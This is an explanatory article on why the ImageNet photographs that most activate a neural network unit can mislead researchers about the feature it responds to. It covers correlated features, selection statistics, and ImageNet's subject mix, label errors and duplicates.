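# ImageNet images as evidence of what neural network units respond to

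## How images are used to find out what a unit responds to

A vision network is a computer program that takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In many networks, the last layer produces a label for the image, such as "goldfinch" or "school bus". A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, determines the steps in between by adjusting millions of weights until the network correctly labels most of a large collection of photographs. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment what a particular part of the trained network does, and they call this work mechanistic interpretability.

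In the most common experiment, researchers run thousands of photographs through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and look at the photographs with the strongest responses. If these all show stripes, it is reasonable to guess that the unit responds to stripes. The photographs mostly come from ImageNet, a collection of labelled web pictures that Deng, Dong and colleagues introduced in *ImageNet* (2009). Researchers tend to test their guess on more photographs from the same collection, so what they can learn depends on what ImageNet's photographs contain and which things appear in them together.

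### Units and activations

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, in which each layer has many small filters. The computer slides each filter over the image, or over the previous layer's output, and records how well the filter's pattern matches the input at each position. Each filter thus produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, also known as a feature map. The filter and its map together make up a channel.

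A unit is the part of a network that a researcher has picked out for study. It may be a single neuron, meaning one cell of one map, which responds to one place in the image. More often it is a whole channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill on which many later studies build, draws this distinction and works mostly with channels. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, define a unit as one map of a convolutional layer, averaged over all its positions. For a map *A* with *H* rows and *W* columns, the average for an image *x* is

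$$a(x) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_{ij}(x)$$

This number is the unit's activation for that image. A feature is any visual property a unit may respond to, such as a curved edge or fur.

Averaging a filter's responses loses information about how they are spread across the image. In a map of 14 by 14 positions (196 in all), the average is 0.5 if one position has a value of 98 and the rest are zero, but it is also 0.5 if every position has a value of 0.5. A small patch that fits the filter very well can therefore produce the same average as a faint texture that covers the whole picture.

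Some studies keep the positions separate for this sort of reason. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a method for splitting up units that respond to several unrelated features, ranks individual locations within images, so one photograph can appear several times in a unit's list. Vision transformers, a newer family of networks, cut the image into patches and process each patch as a "token", so they have no convolutional maps to average. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) uses the numbers in the class token, an extra token that summarizes the whole image.

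### Ranking the photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) describes in full how to rank images by a unit's response in GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network often studied in this literature. The researchers resized 50,000 ImageNet photographs to 256 by 256 pixels, cropped each to the central 224 by 224, and ran them through the network. For each unit they studied, they averaged its activation map for each photograph, sorted the photographs by that average, and kept those at both ends of the list as exemplars.

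GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero before passing them to the next layer, but Borowski and colleagues record the activations before this step. Their lowest-ranked photographs are therefore the ones that lower the average activation the most, rather than those that merely leave the unit near zero.

Exemplars come from the extremes of the ranking. Borowski and colleagues planned to use the 200 highest-ranked and 200 lowest-ranked photographs for each unit, or 0.4% of the set at each end, but a bug in their code reduced the number to 110. Zimmermann and colleagues searched ImageNet's much larger training set of 1.28 million photographs. They needed the top 200 to prepare 20 trials per unit, which is less than 0.02% of the set. An observer who sees only exemplars has no direct evidence of how the unit responds to the other photographs.

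In practice people look at even fewer images. In their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) say it is common to study the nine images that activate a unit most, but warn that these may reflect only one of several types of feature that activate it. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) still use nine strongly activating photographs to explain each feature to their participants, though they add heatmaps and a synthetic image.

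To describe a trained network's units, researchers run a set of images called the probe dataset through the network. Bağcı and colleagues point out that the choice of this dataset defines which concepts anyone can extract. For example, a unit that responds to hairline fractures in X-rays will still have nine images that activate it most strongly in a dataset without X-rays. Those images might show cracked plates or bare twigs, and nobody would guess from them that the unit responds to broken bones.

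### Reference images and query images

A person can guess what a unit responds to from a row of exemplars, but people are good at finding a theme in nine pictures whether or not it is the right one. Borowski and colleagues therefore set up a test in which an observer must use the guess to make a prediction. Zimmermann and colleagues later extended the test to nine networks.

In a hypothetical trial, an observer sees nine photographs on the right of the screen that activate a unit strongly: a robin on a twig, a gull, a peacock and six more birds. On the left are nine that activate it weakly, including a bus, a keyboard and a bowl of soup. These eighteen reference images are meant to show what the unit responds to. In the middle are two query images, a parrot and a teapot. One activates the unit strongly and the other weakly, and the observer must decide which is which. The observer picks the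 parrot, rates their confidence from one to three, and learns that the answer was correct.

Psychologists call this a two-alternative forced choice. Guessing gives 50% correct, so a score well above that suggests the reference images were informative. Participants need no knowledge of neural networks. Borowski and colleagues told their lay participants that the strongly activating pictures were the "favorite images" of a "computer program". Zimmermann and colleagues asked participants which set of reference images the query fitted better.

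The standard trial is deliberately easy. Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper bound on how much the references can help, so they drew the queries from the same extremes of the ranking as the references. Zimmermann and colleagues used as each unit's strongly activating queries the photographs ranked just below those used as references. People score far above chance under these conditions, although Colin and colleagues object that an observer can get some trials right by ruling out the wrong query.

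Reference images can also be artificial. Feature visualization creates an image that activates a unit strongly by starting from random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the activation. According to *Feature Visualization*, the technique is useful because it separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely correlate with those causes.

### Where ImageNet's photographs come from

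ImageNet takes its structure from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that "husky" sits below "working dog" and "working dog" below "dog". Deng and colleagues set out to find 500 to 1,000 good pictures for most of WordNet's 80,000 or so noun entries. They sent the synonyms for each entry to several image search engines. The engines limited the number of results, so they also added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them more than 10,000 candidates per entry on average, but only about one in ten image search results showed the right thing.

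Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the candidate pictures. They saw a batch at a time, with a definition of the category and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the object. They were told to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. Several workers judged each picture independently, and it was added to the collection only if a convincing majority accepted it. The number of votes needed depended on the category, with about five for "Burmese cat" and far fewer for "cat". When a separate group of people rechecked a sample of categories, they found 99.7% of the pictures correct.

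Interpretability studies rarely use the whole collection, which had grown to some 14 million images by 2014. They use the part that served for a yearly competition in image recognition, in the form it has had since 2012. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give its make-up. It has 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and three separate sets of photographs:

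| Set | Photographs | Per category |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 |
| Validation | 50,000 | 50 |
| Test | 100,000 | 100 |

The training photographs come directly from ImageNet. For the other two sets, the organisers gathered new photographs by the same method and divided them at random. Developers train networks on the training set and use the validation set to check how well a network does on photographs it was not trained on. The validation set is also convenient for studying units because it is small enough to run through a network quickly and covers every category equally.

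Each photograph has one label, which names one object. The workers who approved a picture of a goldfinch checked whether it showed a goldfinch, but did not record whether the beak was visible or what was behind the bird. The competition's organisers later added boxes around the labelled objects in many of the photographs, but a box around a goldfinch contains both its feathers and its beak. A researcher cannot find pictures of feathers without beaks by filtering on the labels.

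ImageNet became the usual source of exemplars mainly because most of the networks in these studies, including GoogLeNet, were trained on it. A network's training photographs are an obvious place to look for what its units came to respond to. This reason is weaker for newer networks. Two of the nine networks that Zimmermann and colleagues compared were first trained on 400 million images from LAION, a far larger web collection, but the trials on their units still used ImageNet photographs.

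ImageNet's size and availability also help explain its wide use. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024), it had over three million labelled images when it appeared, while the collections then in common use had tens of thousands at most. The same article reports that the original paper had more than 76,000 citations by November 2024. The 2012 competition set, which the ImageNet team describes as the most used part of the collection, is on Kaggle, a website for sharing data. New studies that use this set can also compare their results with older ones. Researchers still use it. Bağcı and colleagues mention it as a common choice in related work, and *Complete or Sparse* analyses the units of four networks by running all 50,000 validation images through them.

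### The feather example

The photographs that most activate a unit can leave it unclear which feature the unit responds to. In an appendix on methods, Zimmermann and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its most activating ImageNet photographs would probably show birds, which also have beaks and claws and often appear against greenery or blue sky, so an observer would have no good way to single out feathers. The passage reports no measurement, but Nguyen and colleagues had made the same point four years earlier with a picture of a bird on a tree branch, from which a viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch.

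The trial with the parrot and the teapot has the same weakness. Suppose the unit in that trial is the feather unit. An observer who concluded "feathers" from the nine birds picks the parrot, but so does one who concluded "beaks" or "animals". The experimenter cannot tell these observers apart, because the query photographs come from the same collection as the references and have the same features bundled together. A correct answer shows that the observer can predict the unit's response to photographs of this kind, but not that the observer knows which feature raises the activation. An observer with the wrong feature in mind could still mispredict the response to a feather duster or a plucked chicken.

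Zimmermann and colleagues name two difficulties. Their main concern is co-occurrence, meaning that features seldom appear alone in photographs. Birds have both feathers and beaks, for example, so any collection of bird photographs will show the two together. The second difficulty, which they mention only in brackets, is the idiosyncrasies of the dataset, or the regularities that come from how it was put together. ImageNet's makers searched the web for nouns and kept the pictures in which people could recognise the object, which favours some subjects and framings over others.

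If two features appear together only because of how ImageNet's images were chosen, using a different collection may separate them, or at least reveal the problem, because the top images will change even though the unit has not. Changing collections will not separate features that occur together in nature, such as beaks and feathers. For those, a researcher has to find or make images that show one feature without the other.

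Blue sky appears behind birds in photographs partly because birds fly, and partly because of how people photograph them and how search engines rank the results. One can count how often sky appears behind the birds in a given collection, but counting photographs cannot show whether a unit's activation depends on the sky.

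## Why the most activating images leave the feature ambiguous

The feather example is ambiguous because of how researchers select the images, and the same thing can happen with any unit and any image collection. Let *D* be the probe dataset and *a*(*x*) the unit's activation for image *x*. The top-*k* set consists of the *k* images with the highest activations:

$$T_k \subset D, \qquad |T_k| = k, \qquad a(x) \ge a(x') \ \text{ for all } x \in T_k,\ x' \in D \setminus T_k$$

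Someone who sees only these images knows that each activates the unit at least as strongly as any image left out. Suppose they explain the unit by a single feature, and let *F* be the set of images in *D* that contain it. The explanation fits everything they have seen as long as *F* contains every image in *T*ₖ. In the feather example, "feathers", "beaks" and "animals" all pass this test.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, reach the same conclusion by asking how to score a verbal explanation of a unit. A common method is to show people the highly activating images and ask whether the explanation fits them. This measures recall, the share of highly activating images that contain the concept. In their example, a unit responds only to pets, so of six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo), only the dogs and the cat activate it. They compare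 recall with precision, which is the share of images containing the concept that activate the unit. They also compare it with intersection over union, which is the number of images that both contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
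| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" and "animal" tie on recall because recall does not count the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. Intersection over union counts them and gives the right answer, "pet", but only because the collection happens to include animals that are not pets. In the framework of Oikarinen and colleagues, every score depends on two lists: the unit's activations, and labels that record which images contain the concept. If the pictures with feathers were exactly the pictures with beaks, "feathers" and "beaks" would have identical labels, and no such score could separate them.

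### How selection raises a correlated feature

Few pairs of features always appear together, but even a moderate correlation between two features can fill a unit's most activating images with one that has no effect on the unit.

Suppose a researcher could measure how much of feature *A* (say, feathers) and feature *B* (say, foliage) each photograph contains. Put both on a scale where the average photograph scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1, and let *r* be the correlation between them. The unit reads *A* and nothing else, so *a*(*x*) = *A*(*x*). If the two features are jointly normal, then

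$$B = rA + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E$$

where *E* is the part of *B* that is independent of *A*. The researcher ranks the photographs by activation, which here means by *A*. This ranking has no bearing on *E*, so *E* averages about zero among the top images, as it does everywhere else. Averaging both sides over the top-*k* set leaves

$$\overline{B}_{T_k} \approx r\,\overline{A}_{T_k}$$

Selecting on *A* raises the mean of *B* by *r* times the rise in the mean of *A*. Statisticians have known this for decades. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits David and Galambos with a version that holds for each rank separately. Geneticists call the rise in *A* the "selection differential", which *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics* (2022) defines as the mean of the top *k* values, measured in standard deviations from the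 population mean.

Take the top 200 of 50,000 photographs, or 0.4%. In a normal distribution the cut-off for the top 0.4% is 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the values beyond it average

$$\frac{\varphi(2.65)}{0.004} \approx 2.96$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve. With *r* = 0.6, the selected photographs therefore average about 0.6 × 2.96 ≈ 1.78 standard deviations above the mean in *B*, although the unit ignores *B*. More than 98% of them contain more foliage than the average photograph does. Narrowing the selection increases the effect. The top nine photographs average about 3.8 in *A* and 2.3 in *B*.

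Photographs that would expose the mistake are common in the full collection. At this correlation, about 7,400 of the 50,000 have more feathers and less foliage than average. Only about three of these are in the top 200, and there is roughly a 2% chance that the top nine include any. About 7,400 others have more foliage and fewer feathers than average. They would be just as informative, but they never appear among the top images because they activate the unit weakly.

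The selected photographs are still more extreme in *A* than in *B*. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) describes this as a general pattern in which extreme cases of one variable are seldom equally extreme in another that correlates with it. Someone with exact measurements of both features could use the gap between 2.96 and 1.78 to work out which one the unit responds to. A person looking at nine pictures of birds among leaves doesn't have those measurements and has no obvious way to compare an unusual amount of feather with an unusual amount of leaf.

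The same model shows how an observer who judges only by foliage would do in the forced-choice test. If one query image comes from the top 200 and the other from the bottom 200, this observer chooses correctly more than 99% of the time. For two photographs drawn at random, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi} \approx 0.70$$

An observer with the wrong feature in mind makes almost no mistakes when the queries are extreme but often makes mistakes when they are ordinary.

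The foliage in this example is incidental, but it could as easily have been the feature the unit responds to. Nguyen and colleagues used optimisation to make pictures that would cause an image-captioning network to output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got trees and branches with no birds. When they used Photoshop to remove the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the network still reported a bird. This result concerns the output of a whole network rather than one unit, but it shows that the less obvious of two correlated features can be the one the network responds to.

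### Birds and feather boas

Real features are often simply present or absent, so the normal curve is a rough model. For these features, it is easier to count photographs. If the unit responds to feathers, the useful test cases are pictures of feathers without birds. ImageNet has some, since one of its 1,000 classes is the feather boa, a fluffy scarf worn with costumes. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020), a machine-learning study that merged ImageNet's bird classes into a single category, counts 59 of them. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), an audit of ImageNet's wildlife pictures, counts 57 because it excludes domestic breeds, which removes the cock and the hen.

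At 50 per class, the validation set has 2,950 photographs of birds and 50 of boas. Suppose that the feather unit's activations have the same distribution in both groups, and that the nine highest all come from these 3,000 photographs. Each is then equally likely to make the top nine, and the chance that none of the nine shows a boa is

$$\frac{\binom{2950}{9}}{\binom{3000}{9}} \approx \left(\frac{59}{60}\right)^9 \approx 0.86$$

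A researcher who looks at the top nine photographs will therefore see only birds about 86% of the time, even though boas activate the unit just as well. The researcher would need to look at about 41 photographs for an even chance of seeing a boa, and more than 170 for a 95% chance. A larger collection with the same proportions would not help, because these chances depend on the ratio of boas to birds.

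The assumption of equal distributions is a simplification. Feather boas might activate the unit more strongly than birds do, because they are all feather. They could then replace birds among the most activating images and show that the unit responds to feathers rather than birds specifically. They might also activate it less, if their dyed, fluffy feathers differ from the ones the unit learned from. ImageNet also has a class for quill pens, and including this second source of feathers without birds lowers the 86% to about 74%.

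Even if a boa does appear, the viewer may dismiss it as noise in the unit's responses. It would probably be the only boa among the nine images, since the chance of two or more is about 1%, and the other eight would show birds. Yet a single boa is enough to refute "beaks" as the only feature that produces a strong activation.

### Second preferences

The top images can also leave out features the unit responds to, as Nguyen and colleagues warned. Some units respond to several varieties of one thing. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives the example of a unit for the class "grocery store", which has to respond to both rows of produce and a storefront. Other units, called polysemantic, respond to unrelated things.

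If a unit responds even slightly more strongly to one of its features, the others can be missing from its top-ranked images. Suppose a unit is shown 1,000 photographs of skis and 1,000 of dogs. Its activations are normally distributed in each group with the same standard deviation, but the average for dogs is 1.5 standard deviations lower. There is roughly a 95% chance that the top nine photographs all show skis. Yet if someone draws one photograph from each group at random, the dog activates the unit more strongly about one time in seven. The assumption of normal distributions has some empirical support. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), a study of language models, reports that a neuron's activations for each concept are roughly normal, with different means for different concepts.

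In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found a real unit much like this one in ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They divided the range between zero and each unit's highest activation into eight equal bands and counted the ImageNet classes of the photographs in each band. For unit 136 in the network's last stage, the top bands contained snow and skiing, while lower bands contained mostly dogs and similar animals. Earlier methods for describing units, which rely on the strongest activations, had missed the dogs. The two preferences may not be independent. ImageNet has a class for dogsleds, and its pictures tend to contain both dogs and snow, so the unit may respond to both partly because they appear together.

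Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether their units might behave differently just below the extremes. They found that activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, and took this as a reason to expect similar behaviour in the extreme tail and slightly below it. But a single peak is weak evidence against a second preference. Two equally large bell curves with the same spread merge into one peak whenever their means are no more than two standard deviations apart. The curves for skis and dogs would merge in this way.

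### Images that the collection lacks

As with the unit for hairline fractures, the collection may contain nothing close to what a unit responds to most. Nguyen and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of using existing photographs: the space of possible images is so vast that many informative ones will be missing from any dataset. In symbols,

$$\max_{x \in D} a(x) \le \sup_{x} a(x)$$

where the right-hand side covers every possible image. The ranking gives no indication of how large the gap is.

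The feather unit shows how such a gap could arise even with thousands of relevant photographs. Suppose the unit's filter outputs 8 wherever it meets feathers and 0 elsewhere. Since researchers average the filter's output over all positions, a bird that covers 40% of the picture gives an activation of 3.2, while a close-up of plumage that fills the frame would give 8. If the collection contains whole birds but no close-ups, the top nine will be the birds that take up the most space, and a viewer might conclude that the unit responds to large birds, or to birds near the camera. A close-up would correct this mistake, but the viewer can't tell from the top nine that close-ups are missing.

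### The middle of the range

Most inputs activate a given unit moderately or hardly at all. To find out how much the highest activations matter for the network's output, Oikarinen and Weng set the activations of ResNet-50's units to zero, one unit at a time. They measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of error) on each photograph in ImageNet's validation set. They added up the size of these changes, whether good or bad, and calculated what share came from the photographs that activated the unit most.

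| Most activating photographs | Share of the set | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last stage | Share of impact, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

An explanation that correctly described a unit's behaviour on its top 100 photographs would cover about 1.5% of the unit's effect on the network. The figures depend on switching the unit off by setting its activation to zero. If a unit's usual activation is well above zero, this changes the network's output on nearly every photograph, including those that contain nothing the unit is selective for. Replacing the activation with the unit's average would avoid this and might give the top images a larger share.

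The content of the photographs also changes quickly further down the ranking. In the earlier *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for naming units automatically, Oikarinen and Weng sampled from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of images for the units that were easiest to interpret. The units' descriptions fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples showed different things. Descriptions of colours and other simple features held up better than those of complex ones. They suggest that this is partly because the probe dataset has few images of each complex concept. In ImageNet's validation set, each class has 50 photographs, which is 0.1% of the total. If a unit responded perfectly to a single species of bird, all the images below its top 0.1% would have to show something else. The change of subject therefore doesn't prove that a unit also responds to a second feature, but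 it does mean that one can infer little about the rest of the images from a description based on the top ones. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco make the related point in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) that researchers who look only at exceptionally high activations may dismiss units as uninterpretable when those units make sense at lower activations.

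O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, tested this on a small network with a shortcut they had planted in its training data. The network learned to classify white squares, ovals and hearts on a black background, and squares were often on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the case they discuss most, position correctly indicated the shape in about 60% of the images. They then ranked images by the network's score for "square". The top six were all large squares, which did not reveal that position mattered. Six images from the middle of the ranking, where the score changes sign, included three non-squares on the left. The network had evidently learned to use a left-hand position as evidence for a square, but this was visible only when the evidence from the shape was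 weak. Six images are a small sample, but a separate comparison of the network's internal representations also found traces of position.

The top images make an irrelevant feature look important in the foliage example and a relevant feature look irrelevant in this experiment. Someone who sees only the top images cannot tell whether either error has occurred.

### When the top images are enough

Exemplars still have advantages. They are real photographs that activate the unit, so they show what drives it on the kind of input it meets in use. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) grant that a network processes exemplars like any other natural image, which may not be true of synthetic images, although their theoretical limits on feature visualization apply to exemplars too. Oikarinen and Weng found that the top 100 photographs had more than seven times the impact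 of an average hundred, and ten times in the last stage. For some units, the exemplars also share a clear theme. Borowski and colleagues observed that the units their participants found easiest seemed to correspond to clear parts of objects.

Weakly activating images narrow the choice further, because a single-feature explanation has to fit all of the top images and none of the bottom ones. In the example with the six animals, the bear, the monkey and the flamingo rule out "animal", and the cat among the top three rules out "dog". How much the bottom images help depends on what they show. Buses and keyboards rule out "photograph" or "object with an outline", but they cannot separate feathers from beaks because they have neither. Correlated features in general pose the same problem. At *r* = 0.6, the bottom 200 photographs average 1.78 standard deviations below the mean in *B*, so they tend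 to lack both features. A bat or a lizard with a weak activation would be far more useful than a bus or a keyboard, since it would rule out "animal" but not "feathers".

The top images identify a feature well when they have little else in common. If the nine photographs that activate a unit most show a fire engine, a strawberry, a cardinal's robe and six other red things, it is hard to think of another feature they all share. Simple features like colours appear in many different settings, so no other single feature correlates strongly with them. Animal parts are harder to identify because photographs that show one part usually show other parts of the animal too.

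Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone predicting which wildlife camera pictures will strongly activate the unit can call it a beak unit or a feather unit and be right nearly every time, as long as the animals on camera have both or neither. But the two labels lead to different predictions for pictures of feathers without beaks, such as those in a costume shop's catalogue.

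## What ImageNet's photographs contain and how that shapes the top images

Whether a beak unit and a feather unit have different top images depends on the photographs in the collection. Researchers have audited ImageNet repeatedly, mostly to check whether it fairly tests image classifiers. Their counts also help predict what a unit's top images will show and where a viewer is likely to misinterpret them.

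### Telling collections apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to recognise which of 12 image collections, including ImageNet, a picture came from, using 1,000 images from each. Its best accuracy on new images was 39%, compared with 8% for guessing. Some collections favour street scenes and others single objects, which makes the task easier, so they repeated the test with cropped pictures of cars from five collections. The classifier was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The ImageNet cars it recognised most easily were racing cars, whereas those from Caltech-101 were mostly side views.

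If a unit responds to wheels, its top photographs from ImageNet might well show racing cars, and a viewer would also have to consider whether it responds to tarmac or sponsors' logos. The same unit's top photographs from a collection of street scenes might show parked hatchbacks.

The classifiers of 2011 were weak by later standards. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the experiment with a modern network and much larger collections, using a million training images from each. They tested ten groups of three collections, each group including ImageNet, and the network correctly identified the source of 68% to 93% of new images (guessing would give 33%). With six collections, it reached 69%. The network might have relied on traces of image compression, but in a group of three without ImageNet, blurring the images or adding noise only lowered the accuracy from 85%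 to between 75% and 81%. When Liu and He divided a single collection into three at random, the network did no better than chance on new images, as expected.

They also gave the task to 20 machine-learning researchers, again using three collections that did not include ImageNet. The researchers could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked but averaged 45%, compared with the network's 85%. People evidently have trouble seeing much of what distinguishes one collection from another. Someone who checks a unit's top images for quirks of the collection will notice racing cars but may miss regularities that a network can detect.

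### The mix of subjects

ImageNet's 1,000 categories are far from an even sample of what people see. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* that dog breeds make up more than 10% of the collection. There are over 100 categories of dogs and 59 of birds, but only three of people: ballplayer, groom and scuba diver.

Nine validation photographs drawn at random will include at least one dog more than 60% of the time, so a dog or two among a unit's top nine is weak evidence that the unit responds to dogs. The training set has the same mix, and a network can tell that many breeds apart only if some of its units respond to differences in ears, muzzles and coats. If many of a network's units have dogs among their top images, that is partly because of how ImageNet's makers chose the categories.

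ImageNet has hardly any categories for people, so the top photographs for units that respond to parts of people will mostly come from categories of things that people wear, hold or use. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, mention fingers as a feature that tends to appear in pictures of Band-Aids. A unit that responds to fingers could therefore have pictures of Band-Aids as its top photographs.

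Other subjects are missing from ImageNet altogether. *DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in CLIP, a network trained on a very large, undisclosed set of captioned images. Feature visualization of this unit produces pictures that suggest *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no *Star Wars* pictures, and the ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most do not reveal the theme.

The selection can also be narrow within a category. Kisel and colleagues found that 34 of the 50 validation photographs of planetariums show the same building in Buenos Aires. If a unit responded equally to all 50 and more weakly to everything else, about six of its top nine photographs would show this building, and a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit prefers some detail of its architecture. The training set has a wider range of planetariums and many real canoes. All the validation photographs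 labelled "canoe" show kayaks, so a unit that responds to both kinds of boat could look like a kayak unit when its top images come from the validation set and a canoe unit when they come from the training set.

### Several objects under one label

Many ImageNet photographs clearly show a single object, but many others show several equally prominent ones, as Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) note in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out that the workers who checked the pictures only had to confirm one proposed label, so a photograph's label depends on which search found it.

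The most thorough count comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), for which seven trained annotators went through all 50,000 validation photographs with suggestions from AI models. The annotators drew a box around each object that belonged to one of the 1,000 categories and that a person would notice straight away.

| What the annotators found | Photographs | Share |
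|---|---|---|
| One category, original label correct | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One category, original label wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several categories, original label among them | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several categories, original label not among them | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any of the categories | 1,886 | 3.8% |

A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category. Earlier audits put the share between 11% and 22%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to their initial approach of labeling every object they could find, however small.

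Labels don't affect which photographs rank highest, because the ranking uses only activations. They matter when a researcher uses them to describe a unit, as Oikarinen and Weng did when they counted the classes in each band of activations. Kisel and colleagues report that one photograph labelled "computer mouse" contains objects from at least 11 other categories, including a keyboard, a monitor, a desk and a printer. If a unit responds only to keyboards, its top photographs might carry all of these labels, and the unit would seem to respond to several kinds of object.

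Units that respond to different objects can have similar top photographs if those objects nearly always appear together. Kisel and colleagues give sea anemones and anemone fish, and microphones and stages, as examples. A unit that responds to an anemone's tentacles and one that responds to the fish's orange and white bands could have much the same top photographs, some labeled "sea anemone" and others "anemone fish".

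The new annotations should make such cases easier to resolve. A researcher can now search for validation photographs that have a box for an anemone but none for a fish. This doesn't help with beaks and feathers, because the annotators didn't label animal parts.

The box around an object covers 33% of the picture on average. This average includes secondary objects, so the main object is usually larger, but grass, water or a tabletop often fills a good part of the frame. Because a unit's activation is an average over all positions, a unit that responds only faintly to grass can have dogs on lawns as its top photographs.

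Volkov and colleagues did not report how close the objects are to the centre. A result from Torralba and Efros weakly suggests that ImageNet favours views of single objects. A classifier they trained to find cars in ImageNet did much better on Caltech-101, where the object usually sits in the middle, than on a collection of whole scenes. The evidence is weak because classifiers trained on other collections also did well on Caltech-101. When photographers centre an object and show all of it, the exemplars for a unit that responds to one part will contain the whole object, and cropping to the middle of the picture removes some of the surroundings that might have varied.

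### Wrong labels

The original labels are wrong for about 12% of the validation photographs, counting the 3.8% that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. Deng and colleagues found errors in only 0.3% of a sample they rechecked from the original collection, and *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of 6% for the validation set. These estimates come from different photographs and different standards of checking, so they don't show that the labels have become less reliable. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier rounds of corrections and found that the correctors often disagreed with one another.

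Label errors are concentrated in categories that take expertise to identify. *Bugs in the Data*, which checked 269 categories of mostly wild animals with help from ecologists, found that 12% of the labels were wrong overall, and more than 90% in some categories. Kisel and colleagues hired an expert on the weasel family to check the 50 validation photographs labelled "black-footed ferret", an endangered American species. Only one shows a black-footed ferret, and four in five show domestic ferrets, often indoors or with people. A researcher who trusts the labels might describe a unit as responding to a wild animal when its top photographs show pets, and would then look for the wrong kind of background.

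Wrong labels in the training set may also affect what a unit responds to. Kisel and colleagues ran a separate classifier over the training photographs labelled "tiger cat", a kind of striped domestic cat, and it identified 24% of them as tigers. A network that has to give tigers and striped cats the same label might well develop a unit that responds to both. Anyone who expected the unit to follow zoological categories could mistake it for a polysemantic one, although both animals have stripes.

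### Repeated pictures

Two nearly identical photographs usually produce nearly identical activations. If one is among a unit's top nine images, the other probably is too, which leaves the viewer eight different pictures to learn from instead of nine. Near copies also make the forced-choice test easier, because an observer can answer correctly by noticing that a query nearly duplicates a reference, without knowing what the unit responds to.

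Kisel and colleagues searched for repeats automatically and then checked the candidates by eye. In the validation set they found 29 pairs of identical photographs and another 69 photographs in groups of near-duplicates, such as mirrored copies or two shots of the same dam. In the training set, 5,836 photographs had at least one identical copy. These are well under 1% of either set, so most units' exemplars should be free of obvious repeats. The search may have missed some near-duplicates, though, and a category can be repetitive even when its photographs are not copies, as the planetarium category is.

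Another 797 validation photographs appear in the training set, always under a different label. Researchers who use the validation set because the network wasn't trained on it should exclude these photographs.

### Backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested how much the background reveals about an object. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad categories, such as dog, bird, insect and fish, and trained networks on the photographs with the objects hidden. The networks named the hidden object's category correctly about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The hidden area still showed the object's rough size and position, but most of the information presumably came from the background. Fish and water will therefore tend to appear together in a unit's top photographs, whether the unit responds only to fish or only to water.

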